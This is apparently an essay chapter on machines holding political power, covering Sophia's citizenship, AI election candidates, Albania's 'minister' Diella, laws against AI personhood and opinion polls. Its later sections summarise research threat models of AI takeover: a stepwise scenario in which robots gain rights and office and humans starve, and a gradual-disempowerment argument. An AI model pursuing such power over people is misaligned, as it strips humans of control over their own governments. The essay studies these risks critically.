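Taking power back from a machine is easiest early on, when nobody can prove that the machine is dangerous, and becomes harder as the danger becomes clear. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma for technology in general in 1980. Fisher needs only a few minutes, but his only evidence of harm is a doctor's boast and a flirtation. The rebels in *Vulcan's Hammer* have ample evidence, because the computer is already killing people, but they have to fight a war. The Erewhonians face both problems. Their machines are still harmless, so the professor has to argue by analogy with potatoes, but the country already depends on machines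 for its food.

People can depend on machines for skills as well as for food. When Unicephalon breaks down in "Stand-By", Americans do not starve, but none of them knows how to be president. The Erewhonians were luckier in this respect, because their professors and judges had kept running the country, though badly, even during the war.

Bad government by humans gives some support to the view of Asimov's Susan Calvin, who preferred the Machines. A man sentenced by an Erewhonian court for being ill would probably accept a competent computer as his judge. The objection that voters can remove a bad human ruler applies only where there are elections. Fisher returns Russia to the control of a Czar whom nobody can vote out. Briskin does ask for an election, but Fischer tries to have him arrested for it, and the computer stops the arrest.

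## Robot citizens, AI candidates and an AI minister: the premise acted out

Since 2017, officials have made a robot a citizen, a chatbot a resident and an avatar a minister, and several people have run for office promising to do what a program told them. In each case a person or a human institution held any legal power, so nobody has yet had to take political power back from a real machine.

### Sophia and Shibuya Mirai

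In October 2017, at an investment conference in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia announced that it had made a robot named Sophia a citizen. Hanson Robotics, a Hong Kong company, had built Sophia with a woman's face and a transparent skull. The government did not explain what rights this citizenship included. Critics pointed out that Sophia appeared on stage without a headscarf, and that Saudi women still needed a male guardian's permission to travel abroad. Migrant workers, about a third of the population, had almost no hope of becoming citizens.

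The Saudi monarchy decided to make the robot a citizen, but Hanson Robotics still owned it. Saudi Arabia abolished slavery in 1962, so it would have been illegal for a company to own a real Saudi citizen.

A few days later, Tokyo's Shibuya ward granted residency to Shibuya Mirai, a chatbot with the profile of a seven-year-old boy. People could talk to it on a messaging app, and the ward hoped they would tell it what they thought of local services. The ward office kept all its powers, and the character was too young to vote.

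In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) describes Sophia as essentially a sophisticated chatbot with a silicone face. He groups the citizenship and the residency with a more serious proposal from the same year. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status for the most advanced robots, as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The idea was dropped after experts protested, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

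### Does a citizen have to get a vote?

If Saudi Arabia meant what it said about Sophia, it is possible to argue that robots must eventually vote:

1. A state has made a robot a citizen.
2. A democracy treats its citizens as equals.
3. Equal citizens take part in governing, which they do mainly by voting.
4. A democracy that has robot citizens must therefore let them vote.

The argument depends on the second step, which assumes that a citizen is owed equality simply for being a citizen, whatever else it is. This step also moves the argument beyond Saudi Arabia, which has no national elections and last held municipal ones in 2015. Saudi Arabia could consistently deny Sophia a vote, since its human citizens have little opportunity to vote themselves.

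Even in a democracy, the law can separate citizenship from the right to vote. In *Minor v. Happersett* (1875), the US Supreme Court agreed that Virginia Minor was a citizen but ruled unanimously that Missouri could still refuse to let her vote. A constitutional amendment later overruled that decision. A supporter of robot suffrage could reply that democracies came to see citizenship without a vote as an injustice. Democracies still accept it for children, but only until they grow up, and they need a reason to permanently deny an adult citizen the vote.

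The obvious reason to deny Sophia a vote is that Hanson Robotics could easily rewrite the robot's opinions, so its vote would be the company's. But that is just as good a reason not to make Sophia a citizen. The argument that a robot citizen should vote therefore works better as a reductio of the Saudi announcement than as a case for robot voters. Sophia should vote if it is the kind of thing that can be an equal, and otherwise its citizenship was only publicity.

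Existing law suggests that Sophia's citizenship was publicity rather than a legal status. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* reports that AI systems count as objects, not persons, wherever the law has ruled on the matter. It adds that the United Nations bases a human's legal identity on facts recorded by a civil registrar, such as name and date and place of birth. Sophia had a name, but the nearest thing it had to a date of birth was the date engineers first switched it on.

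### Candidates with a human on the ballot

Election law usually requires a candidate to be a registered voter, so an AI system can hold a seat only through a human.

| Candidate | Election | Human who would have held the power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alisa | Russian presidency, 2018 | None | Never on the ballot |
| SAM | New Zealand, planned from 2017 | None | Never on the ballot |
| "AI mayor" | Tama, Tokyo, 2018 | Michihito Matsuda | Third, about 4,000 votes |
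| Leader Lars | Danish parliament, 2022 | Members of the Synthetic Party | Too few signatures to run |
| AI Steve | British parliament, 2024 | Steve Endacott | Last, 179 votes |
| VIC | Mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, 2024 | Victor Miller | Lost the primary, 327 votes |

The Danish entry, the Synthetic Party, was an art project. The artists' collective Computer Lars founded it with a technology foundation in May 2022 and trained its chatbot leader on the writings of Danish fringe parties since 1970. The founders wanted to represent Danes who don't vote, and they thought fringe parties were closest to those people. The resulting program included a basic income of 100,000 kroner a month, more than twice the average wage. The party needed about 20,000 signatures to take part in the election that November, but had only 11 a few weeks beforehand.

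Endacott, a businessman, was more serious. He ran for Parliament in Brighton Pavilion in July 2024 as the human behind an avatar called AI Steve. Voters could discuss policy with the avatar at any hour, a panel of local people would score the ideas from these discussions, and Endacott would vote in Parliament as the panel decided. British law would not have bound him to the panel's decisions, because members of Parliament may vote as they like. He received 179 of the more than 50,000 votes cast, about a third of one percent.

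Miller, who worked at a public library, promised to let his chatbot, VIC, make all the mayor's decisions in Cheyenne. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that VIC was not a qualified voter, but local officials let Miller run as himself. Then OpenAI, the San Francisco company whose model VIC ran on, closed Miller's account because its rules did not allow political campaigning. If Miller had won first, he would have held the mayor's legal power, but OpenAI could have shut off VIC without asking anyone in Cheyenne and so stopped him from governing as he had promised.

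A small Japanese party, Path to Rebirth, went further in September 2025, when its new leader, a doctoral student named Koki Okumura, announced that an AI would lead the party and that he would be its assistant. The party had won no seats in that summer's elections, and its founder had stepped down. Okumura officially remained the leader, and the AI was not to dictate how members voted or campaigned.

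In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman points out that automated politicians do not get tired and are hard to bribe, but he objects that answering questions and voting on bills is only part of the work. An elected official also negotiates with colleagues, manages staff and sits on committees, and he found it inconceivable that a chatbot could do all this without human supervision. That objection is weaker now, since AI systems can already work for long stretches as agents, sending messages and negotiating on somebody's behalf. In *Could AI replace politicians?* (2025), he adds that we expect politicians to take responsibility for their decisions, a difficulty that better software doesn't remove. A mayor who makes a disastrous decision can lose an election or go to prison, and it is hard to see what either would mean for VIC.

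### The minister who is not a minister

Albania has gone further than anyone else. In January 2025 its government put a virtual assistant called Diella ("sun") on e-Albania, the website where people apply for official documents. The National Agency for Information Society developed it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026). The government says that by September Diella had handled 972,000 interactions and put its digital seal on 36,000 documents, figures reproduced in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*.

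On September 11, 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella was joining his cabinet. He said it would award every public contract and make the process entirely free of corruption. Rigged contracts are an old problem in Albania and an obstacle to its joining the European Union. The government didn't say who would supervise the system or how it would prevent tampering. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reported that social media users were unimpressed, including one who predicted that in Albania even Diella would be corrupt.

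Rama later explained the attraction to the *New York Times*, in an interview that Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes. He said that technology has no friends, doesn't accept a coffee and isn't afraid of reprisals, while Albania is "a country of cousins." In October 2025 he told a conference in Berlin that Diella was pregnant with 83 children. He meant that each member of parliament from his Socialist Party would get a digital assistant, which would take notes in case the member went out for coffee and forgot to come back. None of the assistants would have a vote.

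The presidential decrees were much less dramatic than the announcement. They appointed Rama and his ministers, and gave Rama, as prime minister, the additional legal duty of setting up and operating a virtual minister.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out those passages. They argued that the president had invented a ministry that the constitution does not provide for, and that Diella did not meet the requirements for a minister. The court rejected the request on October 8, 2026, and published its reasons on November 9. According to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), the court found that Diella is an AI platform without legal personality, cannot act independently and is not a member of the cabinet. The rules on who may be a minister therefore do not apply to it. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin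 e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the judges' finding that Diella is not a ministry either, since it has no organization or property of its own.

Diella survived the challenge because, in law, there was no minister to remove. Lem's judge reasoned similarly when he decided that the robots in the Crab Nebula were nobody. But the court did not approve the appointment. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* stresses that the court rejected the case because of the limits of its own jurisdiction. The court also found that these members of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute over powers between state institutions.

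The judges also set limits for the future. They said that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and that an official given a power by law remains responsible for whatever he does with AI. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that the court wants human supervision and a way to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data. One judge agreed with the result but complained that his colleagues had answered questions they had not been asked.

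Two others, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They held that a minister has to be a human who is politically and legally accountable for decisions, and that presenting Diella as a minister is more than a matter of image. The majority has the stronger argument about the decrees, which do not purport to appoint a machine. But the dissenters have a point about the public. A builder who loses a contract can challenge the official who signed the decision, but he may not think to if the prime minister has told the country that Diella awards the contracts. He would also need to know whether the official had read the file or only approved what the system recommended.

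By then Rama was describing the project more cautiously. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that he told the UN General Assembly on September 25, 2026, that Albania had not created Diella to transfer sovereignty from people to machines. He said no machine has democratic legitimacy, and every public decision must be backed by a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be held accountable. His speech is hard to reconcile with a minister that awards every contract, but it agrees with the court's decision two weeks later.

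After a year, Diella had no staff or budget, and its part in awarding contracts was still unclear, Pérez reports. Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating the agency that built it over an alleged scheme to rig contracts, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The contracts under suspicion did not include Diella's own development, according to 24 Orë's *OCCRP* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by a network of reporters who cover organized crime. Still, the case shows a gap in Rama's reasoning about coffee. The machine may not accept a coffee, but people who might accept one can still choose what data it receives, write the requirements for a contract and run its servers.

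Diella's face and voice belong to Anila Bisha, an actress with a forty-year career, who had agreed to their use for the assistant on e-Albania. She says nobody asked her about using them for a minister, and she sued the government and Rama for a million euros. She told Reuters that strangers call her Diella in the street and take her for a member of the government. In early 2026 a Tirana court refused to suspend Diella immediately but let Bisha's main claim go ahead.

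The Albanian satire *Bilanci njëvjeçar i Diellës*, published by Telegrafi, is a mock review of Diella's first year in office. Diella wonders why big, developed countries still put up with ministers who have natural intelligence. It says it has discovered that corruption in Albania is the operating system, not a bug. It also boasts that it beat the actress in court with the unanswerable argument that it had done no work since becoming minister. Its human colleagues, it adds, have done none either, apart from posting on Facebook and Instagram. Like most of the fiction, the piece uses a machine in office mainly to insult human politicians.

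### Laws against AI personhood

Some American legislators have tried to stop courts from doing what Simak's judge did in "How-2." Idaho was first, with a law in force since July 2022 that says environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood." North Dakota excluded the same things from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah's law, in effect since May 2024, forbids any governmental body to "grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in," AI, bodies of water, land, plants, weather and astronomical objects, among others.

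Utah's legislators were probably more worried about natural features gaining legal rights than about AI. A river in New Zealand and the ecosystems of Ecuador already have such rights, and campaigners in Utah wanted some for the shrinking Great Salt Lake. Legislators who were already denying legal rights to lakes could easily add software to the list.

Utah's law bars both granting and recognizing AI personhood, and the use of both verbs may matter more than its drafters expected. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* distinguishes persons that the law creates, such as companies, from human beings, who are already persons and whom the law only recognizes. Idaho's law mentions only granting, so a judge who believed that a robot was already a person might say that he was only recognizing its personhood. That reading would go against the law's obvious purpose, but it could still succeed.

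A more detailed bill in Ohio, House Bill 469, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property, running a company or marrying a human or another AI. It would also hold owners and developers responsible for any harm the systems caused. Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced the bill in September 2025, and it lapses at the end of 2026 unless the legislature passes it first. Whether a machine can feel anything is a question of fact that a legislature can't settle by vote, but the rule about who pays for the damage doesn't depend on the answer.

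That rule also has the best argument behind it. Chesterman thinks that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and, for now, none should. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. A company can hide its owners too, but courts can sometimes identify the people who made its decisions. An AI system's engineers could say that it had decided for itself.

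None of these laws is needed to keep machines from voting, because American elections already require voters to be adult citizens. The laws bind judges and officials, but the next legislature can repeal them by an ordinary vote, so they would do little against an electorate that had changed its mind.

### What people tell pollsters

Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, asked 1,270 online users in the United States about eleven rights that future robots or AI programs might have. People answered on a five-point scale, scored from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement. Only protection from cruel treatment got a positive average. The right to own assets and the right to life had the lowest averages. People also rejected a right to a nationality, which Sophia had inspired. The researchers did not ask separately about voting.

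Each participant then spent about a minute and a half reading cards with background information and answered again. The most effective cards described companies and a river that already have legal rights. Across all the cards, the average for the right to sue and be sued rose from −0.83 to −0.55. Support for the other unpopular rights also rose, but none of the averages became positive. Lima and colleagues repeated the study with 164 people chosen to represent the US population and found a similar ranking. The cards mostly gave reasons to be open to robot rights, so the results show that opinions could soften but not where they would settle after people had heard both sides.

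Later polling suggests people are more sympathetic when the question assumes the machine can feel. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, an American research group, 38 percent of US adults supported legal rights for sentient AI, but 69 percent favored a ban on developing it.

People seem more willing to be governed by AI than to give it rights. In 2021 researchers at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in eleven countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an AI that had access to citizens' data. Lechterman, who teaches there, reports that 51 percent of Europeans were in favor, along with more than 75 percent of Chinese respondents, 40 percent of Americans and 31 percent of people in Britain. The two surveys put different questions to different groups, but their results are compatible, because someone who thinks of AI as a tool can oppose letting a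 robot own property and still want one in parliament.

The IE question also combined two proposals, so a person who wanted fewer politicians could say yes without caring what replaced them. The European results fit that explanation fairly well. Support reached 66 percent in Spain and 59 percent in Italy, where trust in parliament is low, while most people in the Netherlands were opposed. The Chinese results fit it badly, because people in China usually tell pollsters that they trust their government, though they may not feel free to say otherwise. A better poll would have also offered another replacement, such as citizens chosen by lottery. If the lottery had done as well as the AI, that would have shown that respondents were mostly voting against politicians.

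They also answered more than a year before ChatGPT's release, when few of them had ever had a real conversation with an AI system. Lechterman still cited the poll in January 2025 as evidence of broad support for AI in politics.

Almost a third of the British respondents had liked the idea of AI in Parliament. The closest thing to a test of that figure came in Brighton, where about one voter in three hundred chose AI Steve. The comparison is unfair to the idea, because British voters rarely elect independents of any kind, and people who wanted to get rid of politicians would still have been sending a person, Steve Endacott, to Westminster.

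## What the stories can show about human disempowerment

The AI candidates of 2024 lost badly, and Albania's AI minister was not actually a minister. But two research accounts published in 2025 describe how people could lose control of their governments to machines without first losing a war. In one, robots gain rights, then votes, then public office, while the other describes a loss of control that requires none of these steps.

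### From friends to officeholders

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways AI could lead to "omnicide," the killing of all or almost all humans, into five types. They offer their scenarios as possibilities to avoid, in reply to people who hear that AI might cause extinction and ask, "But how?" In the scenario closest to the satires, nobody sets out to wipe people out:

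1. By 2026 language models handle business correspondence in many industries, and customers get upset when a human answers.
2. From 2027 humanoid robots do laundry, accounts and deliveries. Middle-class professionals increasingly need to own one to keep up.
3. People befriend their robots, which listen patiently and keep secrets. By 2028 or 2029 the public is debating whether robots are sentient, and more and more governments give some of them the same legal rights as humans.
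4. AI systems advise politicians, who all but promise to do whatever their AI recommends. The economy measurably improves. Some countries then let AI systems run for office.
5. In 2030 unionized robots join the workforce as legal persons. They soon do almost all the paid work and most of the buying, and humans become a minority of both consumers and voters.
6. Solar panels bring in more money than crops, so farmland disappears. People protest, but they have neither money nor votes. Machines kill the violent protesters as pests, and most other people starve.

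Frederik Pohl's *Midas World* contains much of this, including robots that consume as well as produce. Pohl's farm robot Zeb loses his job because people have moved to orbit and need less food from Earth, whereas in the 2025 scenario the farms close first and people die as a result. Losing their majority does not harm Pohl's humans, because the robots keep beaming them energy. Critch and Tsimerman leave out this kindness, so their story has no happy ending.

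The last step is economically possible because hungry people can drive up the price of food, and make farming pay again, only if they have money. If an acre of wheat earns $300 from people who have almost nothing, and an acre of solar panels earns $1,000 from machines, the owner puts up panels. Ireland went on exporting grain and cattle during the famine of the 1840s because buyers abroad could pay and the starving could not.

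The scenario has a bigger gap one step earlier, when the robots join the workforce and pledge to donate their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators and supporters. Charities that received most of the world's wages could easily outbid a solar company for some fields. Either the robots break their pledges or they define charity in an unusual way, and it is unclear from the scenario which is true.

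Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through falling birth rates because they want to concentrate on killing, but the satirists include it. In Čapek, a newspaper reports a week without a human birth, and the robots in the McSweeney's guide let each state decide whether to ban sexual reproduction.

### Losing influence without losing the vote

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, tell no story about robot politicians. Their argument concerns what they call the alignment of a society's large systems, meaning how far its economy, culture and government produce what people want. It goes roughly like this:

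1. These systems serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them aligned in two ways. They do it explicitly when they vote or choose what to buy, and implicitly because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work and the thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
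5. The damage spreads between systems. A rich company, for example, can use its money to change the law, and the new law can make it richer.
6. In the end people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may be unable even to feed themselves.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, because implicit influence is easy to overlook until it has gone. A government needs its citizens to pay taxes. Suppose it collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion from people's wages and spending and $20 billion from the owners of machines. A general strike would soon bankrupt it. If the machine owners' share rose to $95 billion, the same strike would cost the government a twentieth of its income. It would also have less financial reason to fund schools and hospitals, because it would rely much less on the taxpayers they help produce.

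Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil and so depends less on its people's consent. Governments have also needed people as soldiers, who can refuse orders that obedient machines would carry out. In August 1991, for example, elite Soviet troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup they were meant to serve collapsed.

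All of this could happen without a machine voting, owning property or holding office. Elections could take place on schedule, with an honest count and only human candidates, while the winners could decide less and less.

The third step is open to doubt. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Both examples suggest a vote can protect people whose labor nobody needs. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and pay income tax, so we can't tell from either case what would happen if almost nobody's work were necessary.

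Another objection, raised in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their influence, yet also expect the economic and political systems around it to become more fragile. If those systems broke down, the chip factories might fail too, and the people who depended on the economy would still suffer. In *R.U.R.*, similarly, the robots inherit a working industrial economy but lack the formula for making more robots.

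| Step | Closest story | How the story differs |
|---|---|---|
| Machines gain legal rights | "How-2" | One reluctant judge grants them all at once |
| Officials do what an AI recommends | "The Evitable Conflict" | Some managers disobey, and the Machines allow for it |
| Machines outvote people | "Servant of the People" | The majority is kind |
| Machines do most of the buying | "The Midas Plague" | They use up goods so that people don't have to |
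| Food production stops paying | None | Pohl's farms shrink because people have left |
| Government lives on taxing machines | The story of Autumn | The plot follows the employer, not the state |
| Machines replace human soldiers | *R.U.R.* | The robots later turn on everyone |
| People vote but steer nothing | "Franchise" | Only one person takes part |

The satires include many elements of human disempowerment but rarely connect the economic ones. Samuel Butler came closest in *Erewhon* (1872), where the professor expects competition rather than votes for machines to put people in bondage. Most later writers chose a verdict, a debate or an election, which makes a better scene than a gradual change in the sources of tax revenue.

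American legislators have concentrated on much the same thing. A law like Utah's, which denies legal personhood to AI, would block the third step of Critch and Tsimerman's scenario while it remained in force, but it would not affect the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which the machines can remain property throughout.

### Can it be wrong to refuse a machine a vote?

Refusing machines the vote is the safe policy if they might end up covering the wheat fields with solar panels, but *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, by the philosophers Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad, gives a reason to feel uneasy about it. Bradley and Saad imagine Emma, an AI who has no vote. She is a computer emulation of a human brain, built from scans of thousands of volunteers, and experts in her world have good evidence that she is conscious. Her exclusion from politics comes last in a list of ten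 wrongs. The company that made her also confines her, deceives her about where she is, erases her memories and deletes copies of her. It also deletes her belief that humans should not dominate AI systems when she starts to form it.

Like Pohl's Zeb, Emma would therefore gain little from the vote, because someone else controls her mind. Comparing her situation to slavery understates this control, because a slaveholder could punish a man for wanting to be free but could not remove the wish.

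The company could answer that all this is the lesser evil, because an emulation with its own political goals might help to disempower humanity, and a more scrupulous company would lose the race to a less scrupulous one. Bradley and Saad reply that people have often excused atrocities against outsiders by pointing to the benefit for insiders. They add that the argument about the race helps to cause the race, because every company that acts on it gives the others a reason to do the same. The second reply is better, because the history of such excuses should make us suspicious of the lesser-evil defense but can't show that a particular danger is imaginary. Bradley and Saad advise against creating minds like Emma's until someone knows how to treat them decently. If nobody builds her before then, nobody has to choose between her rights and human safety.

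Chesterman, who opposes legal personhood for AI at present, calls the analogy between emancipating slaves and recognizing machines "powerful but perilous." He thinks it risks trivializing the human rights movement's achievements and leaves out the difference between a being that feels and one that only simulates feeling. He borrows the term "android fallacy" from Neil Richards and William Smart for the mistake of treating a machine as a moral agent because it behaves socially. Helena Glory makes a similar mistake about the typist in *R.U.R.*

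The two positions are fairly close. Bradley and Saad stipulate that Emma is very probably conscious, while Chesterman is writing about systems that he thinks show no sign of consciousness. He would be open to reconsidering if a machine demonstrated lasting consciousness, empathy and accountability. They disagree about how much proof to require. Bradley and Saad think a system merits moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests of its own. Chesterman says that the law has extended recognition when confronted with "undeniable moral evidence," and that no AI system yet offers any. If experts thought there was a 10 percent chance that a machine could suffer, Bradley and Saad would tell its owner to treat it with care, while Chesterman would still call it property.

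A 10 percent chance that something can suffer may be a good reason not to torture it, but not a good reason to let it choose the government. The stories tend to blur this distinction, starting with Hallemeier's joke about the vote.

Chesterman's history is too generous to the law. Frederick Douglass published his account of life as a slave in 1845. Nobody who read it could seriously doubt that he thought and suffered, yet slavery lasted another twenty years and ended only after a civil war. People who profited from slavery did not find the evidence undeniable, and a company that rented out Emma's labor would have the same motive to overlook evidence that she thinks and suffers.

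But Douglass's testimony was his own, whereas many of the robots in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario argue passionately that they are sentient because people have trained or asked them to. Their eloquence is therefore weak evidence either way, and so is a denial from a robot trained to deny being sentient. Courts would need another kind of evidence, and it isn't clear what that would be.

Fiction writers don't have this problem. When Clifford Simak writes that Albert loves his sons, that is a fact of the story. The parallels with slavery in "How-2," *Tik-Tok* and *Midas World* can be so persuasive because each writer has already decided that the machines have feelings, which a real court would find hardest to establish. Such stories can show what we would owe a machine with feelings, and how people behave when they would rather not know whether it has them, but they can't show whether any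 real machine has feelings.

Some lawyers have used slavery differently, as a model for AI systems that do business. Under Roman law a slave was not a person but could run a business with a fund called the *peculium*, and a few scholars have suggested that an AI system could trade on similar terms. Chesterman replies that long-discarded slave laws are not the strongest case for the idea. Lem's rich washing machines do business through sham companies instead of under rules like the Roman ones.

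### Evidence from things that never happened

Chesterman also reads the history behind Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* as a warning against handing over our judgment to machines. In that history, people rise up in the "Butlerian Jihad" and forbid anyone to make a machine in the likeness of a human mind. The warning may be sound, but a fictional uprising isn't evidence for it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, objected to this habit in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. When he raised the subject of advanced AI, he wrote, people brought up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* more than half the time. They treated the films like the history of another planet, which might or might not repeat itself here, even though they knew the films were fiction. Yudkowsky once caught himself treating fiction as fact too, when he protested that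 a character in a Vernor Vinge novel seemed unimpressive only because the character had lost most of his hardware.

Part of his objection is that writers choose what makes a good story. A film in which humanity dies out without warning would be dull, even if that is more likely than a long war against robots. Correcting for this would not be enough, he argues, because a story cannot express uncertainty. His example is a hero whose sword has a 30 percent chance of being titanium and a 20 percent chance of being an iron crowbar. A novelist has to pick one, and has to make similar choices on every page.

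Each plot choice makes the whole story less likely. Suppose, generously, that there is a 10 percent chance that the United States will ever let robots vote, a 50 percent chance that they would then outnumber people, a 50 percent chance that one would run against a popular congressman, and a 10 percent chance that robots would be too tender-hearted to beat him. If each estimate is conditional on the earlier events, the chance of all four is one in 400. Yet the story feels more believable than any one of these events does as a percentage, because it has concrete details such as a diner and a debate.

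Yudkowsky also thinks that stories let people skip the hardest part of thinking about the future. One bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. Singling out one of 2<sup>100</sup> possible futures therefore takes 100 bits, and the first 98 narrow the list to four. Almost all the evidence is needed just to find the few futures worth discussing. Someone who begins by asking whether we will end up like the people in *The Matrix* has picked out that future without any of this evidence.

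The scenario in which robots take over the farmland is open to the same objection. It gives a single dated sequence of events, and each date makes it more vivid but less probable. Critch and Tsimerman can reply that they only claim it is possible, and one coherent path is enough to answer "But how?", though it doesn't tell us how worried to be. Kulveit and colleagues partly avoid the problem because they don't tell a story, but their argument depends on six linked claims and could fail at any of them.

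*Fictional evidence vs fictional insight*, a 2010 reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that stories provide little evidence but says they can provide insight, mainly by raising a possibility that the reader had never considered and that deserves some weight. This might help ordinary readers, though not a perfect reasoner who had already thought of everything. One commenter objects that in a sane world serious analysis would do this job, not storytelling. That is fair, but fiction sometimes raises a possibility before analysts do. Butler's professor warned of a noiseless bondage about a century and a half before *Gradual Disempowerment* was published.

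A reductio depends even less on predicting the future correctly. "How-2" can show that "not property" does not mean "person" even if nobody ever ships a robot by mistake, because the judge's reasoning is invalid regardless. It is harder to distinguish a premise that the story exposes from a result that the author arranged. One test is to change the invented details and see which results stay the same. If Pohl's robots were ruthless, Congressman O'Hare would lose his seat. If they were kind, as in the story, he would keep it because they let him. The robots decide in both cases, whatever their character. The cozy ending depends on their kindness, so we should not expect it in reality.

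The test is less useful against another of Yudkowsky's complaints, that a story sets the terms of the discussion. A dozen of these satires would give a reader practice in asking whether a robot should vote or would make a good president, but little in asking who pays the government's bills. If *Gradual Disempowerment* is right, a public brought up on robot candidates could keep every machine off the ballot and still overlook a loss of human power caused by a change in who funds the government.

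### Does fiction change what people think of machines?

Scholars of AI rights do mention fiction. In Harris's keyword search, which also found many mentions of Asimov, the phrase "science fiction" appears in 101 of the 270 publications, or 37 percent. *Frankenstein* appears in 30 and *Star Trek* in 23. His published list of science-fiction keywords does not include Simak, Lem, Pohl, Sladek or Kling.

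Harris also notes that many works on his list, such as *Star Wars*, are mostly familiar examples and do not address rights. Fiction played a larger role for the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who started a 1964 paper from the conscious robots of science fiction and remarked that "the civil rights of robots" might become a real problem sooner than anyone expected. Science fiction gave him a starting point, but the reference does not show that a story changed his mind.

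Testing whether stories change minds requires comparing people who have read or watched them with similar people who have not. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young came fairly close with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, as they explain in Good Authority. They asked about autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets, and found that sometimes calling them "killer robots" made no difference. Before asking about the weapons, they asked half the sample which science-fiction films and shows they had seen. They asked the other half afterward. Being reminded of the films and shows made no significant difference overall.

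People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially after the reminder. But Carpenter and Young did not assign the viewing, so the films may not be the cause. People who already worry about machines may like films about them. In open-ended answers, few respondents mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

An experiment in Germany controlled what participants watched, showing some a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a different film. Those who saw the robot had a clearer idea afterward of what humanoid robots are. A clearer idea was associated with feeling more connected to such robots, which was associated with being more willing to buy or use one. The pattern was still there two weeks later. This is the most direct evidence of the group, though the experiment didn't look at willingness to vote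 for a robot.

Other studies are indirectly relevant. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) found that after watching videos suggesting that robots could have conscious minds, people expected to be more comfortable in a shop or restaurant with robot staff and were more likely to choose a pro-robot organization for a donation. They also saw robots as a greater threat to what makes humans special. Novels about robots usually make the same suggestion about robot minds, though the videos were not fiction. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* found in three experiments that dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action. None of that fiction was about AI, and "Servant of the People" would probably not make readers want to take such action.

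This evidence is weak because none of these studies tested a satire about machines that vote or govern, or measured whether readers became better at noticing a loss of political influence.

*The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) proposes experiments that simulate a future technology, assign people to different versions of that future and record what they do. It acknowledges that scientists have avoided such work because it is hard to know whether people would behave the same way in the real future. But a mock town council would be cheap to set up. AI members could hold most of the votes in one version, while in another humans would hold all the votes but an AI system would write the budget and supply most of the town's income. Half the participants could read Pohl beforehand. The researchers could then compare how long each group took to notice that it had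 lost control.
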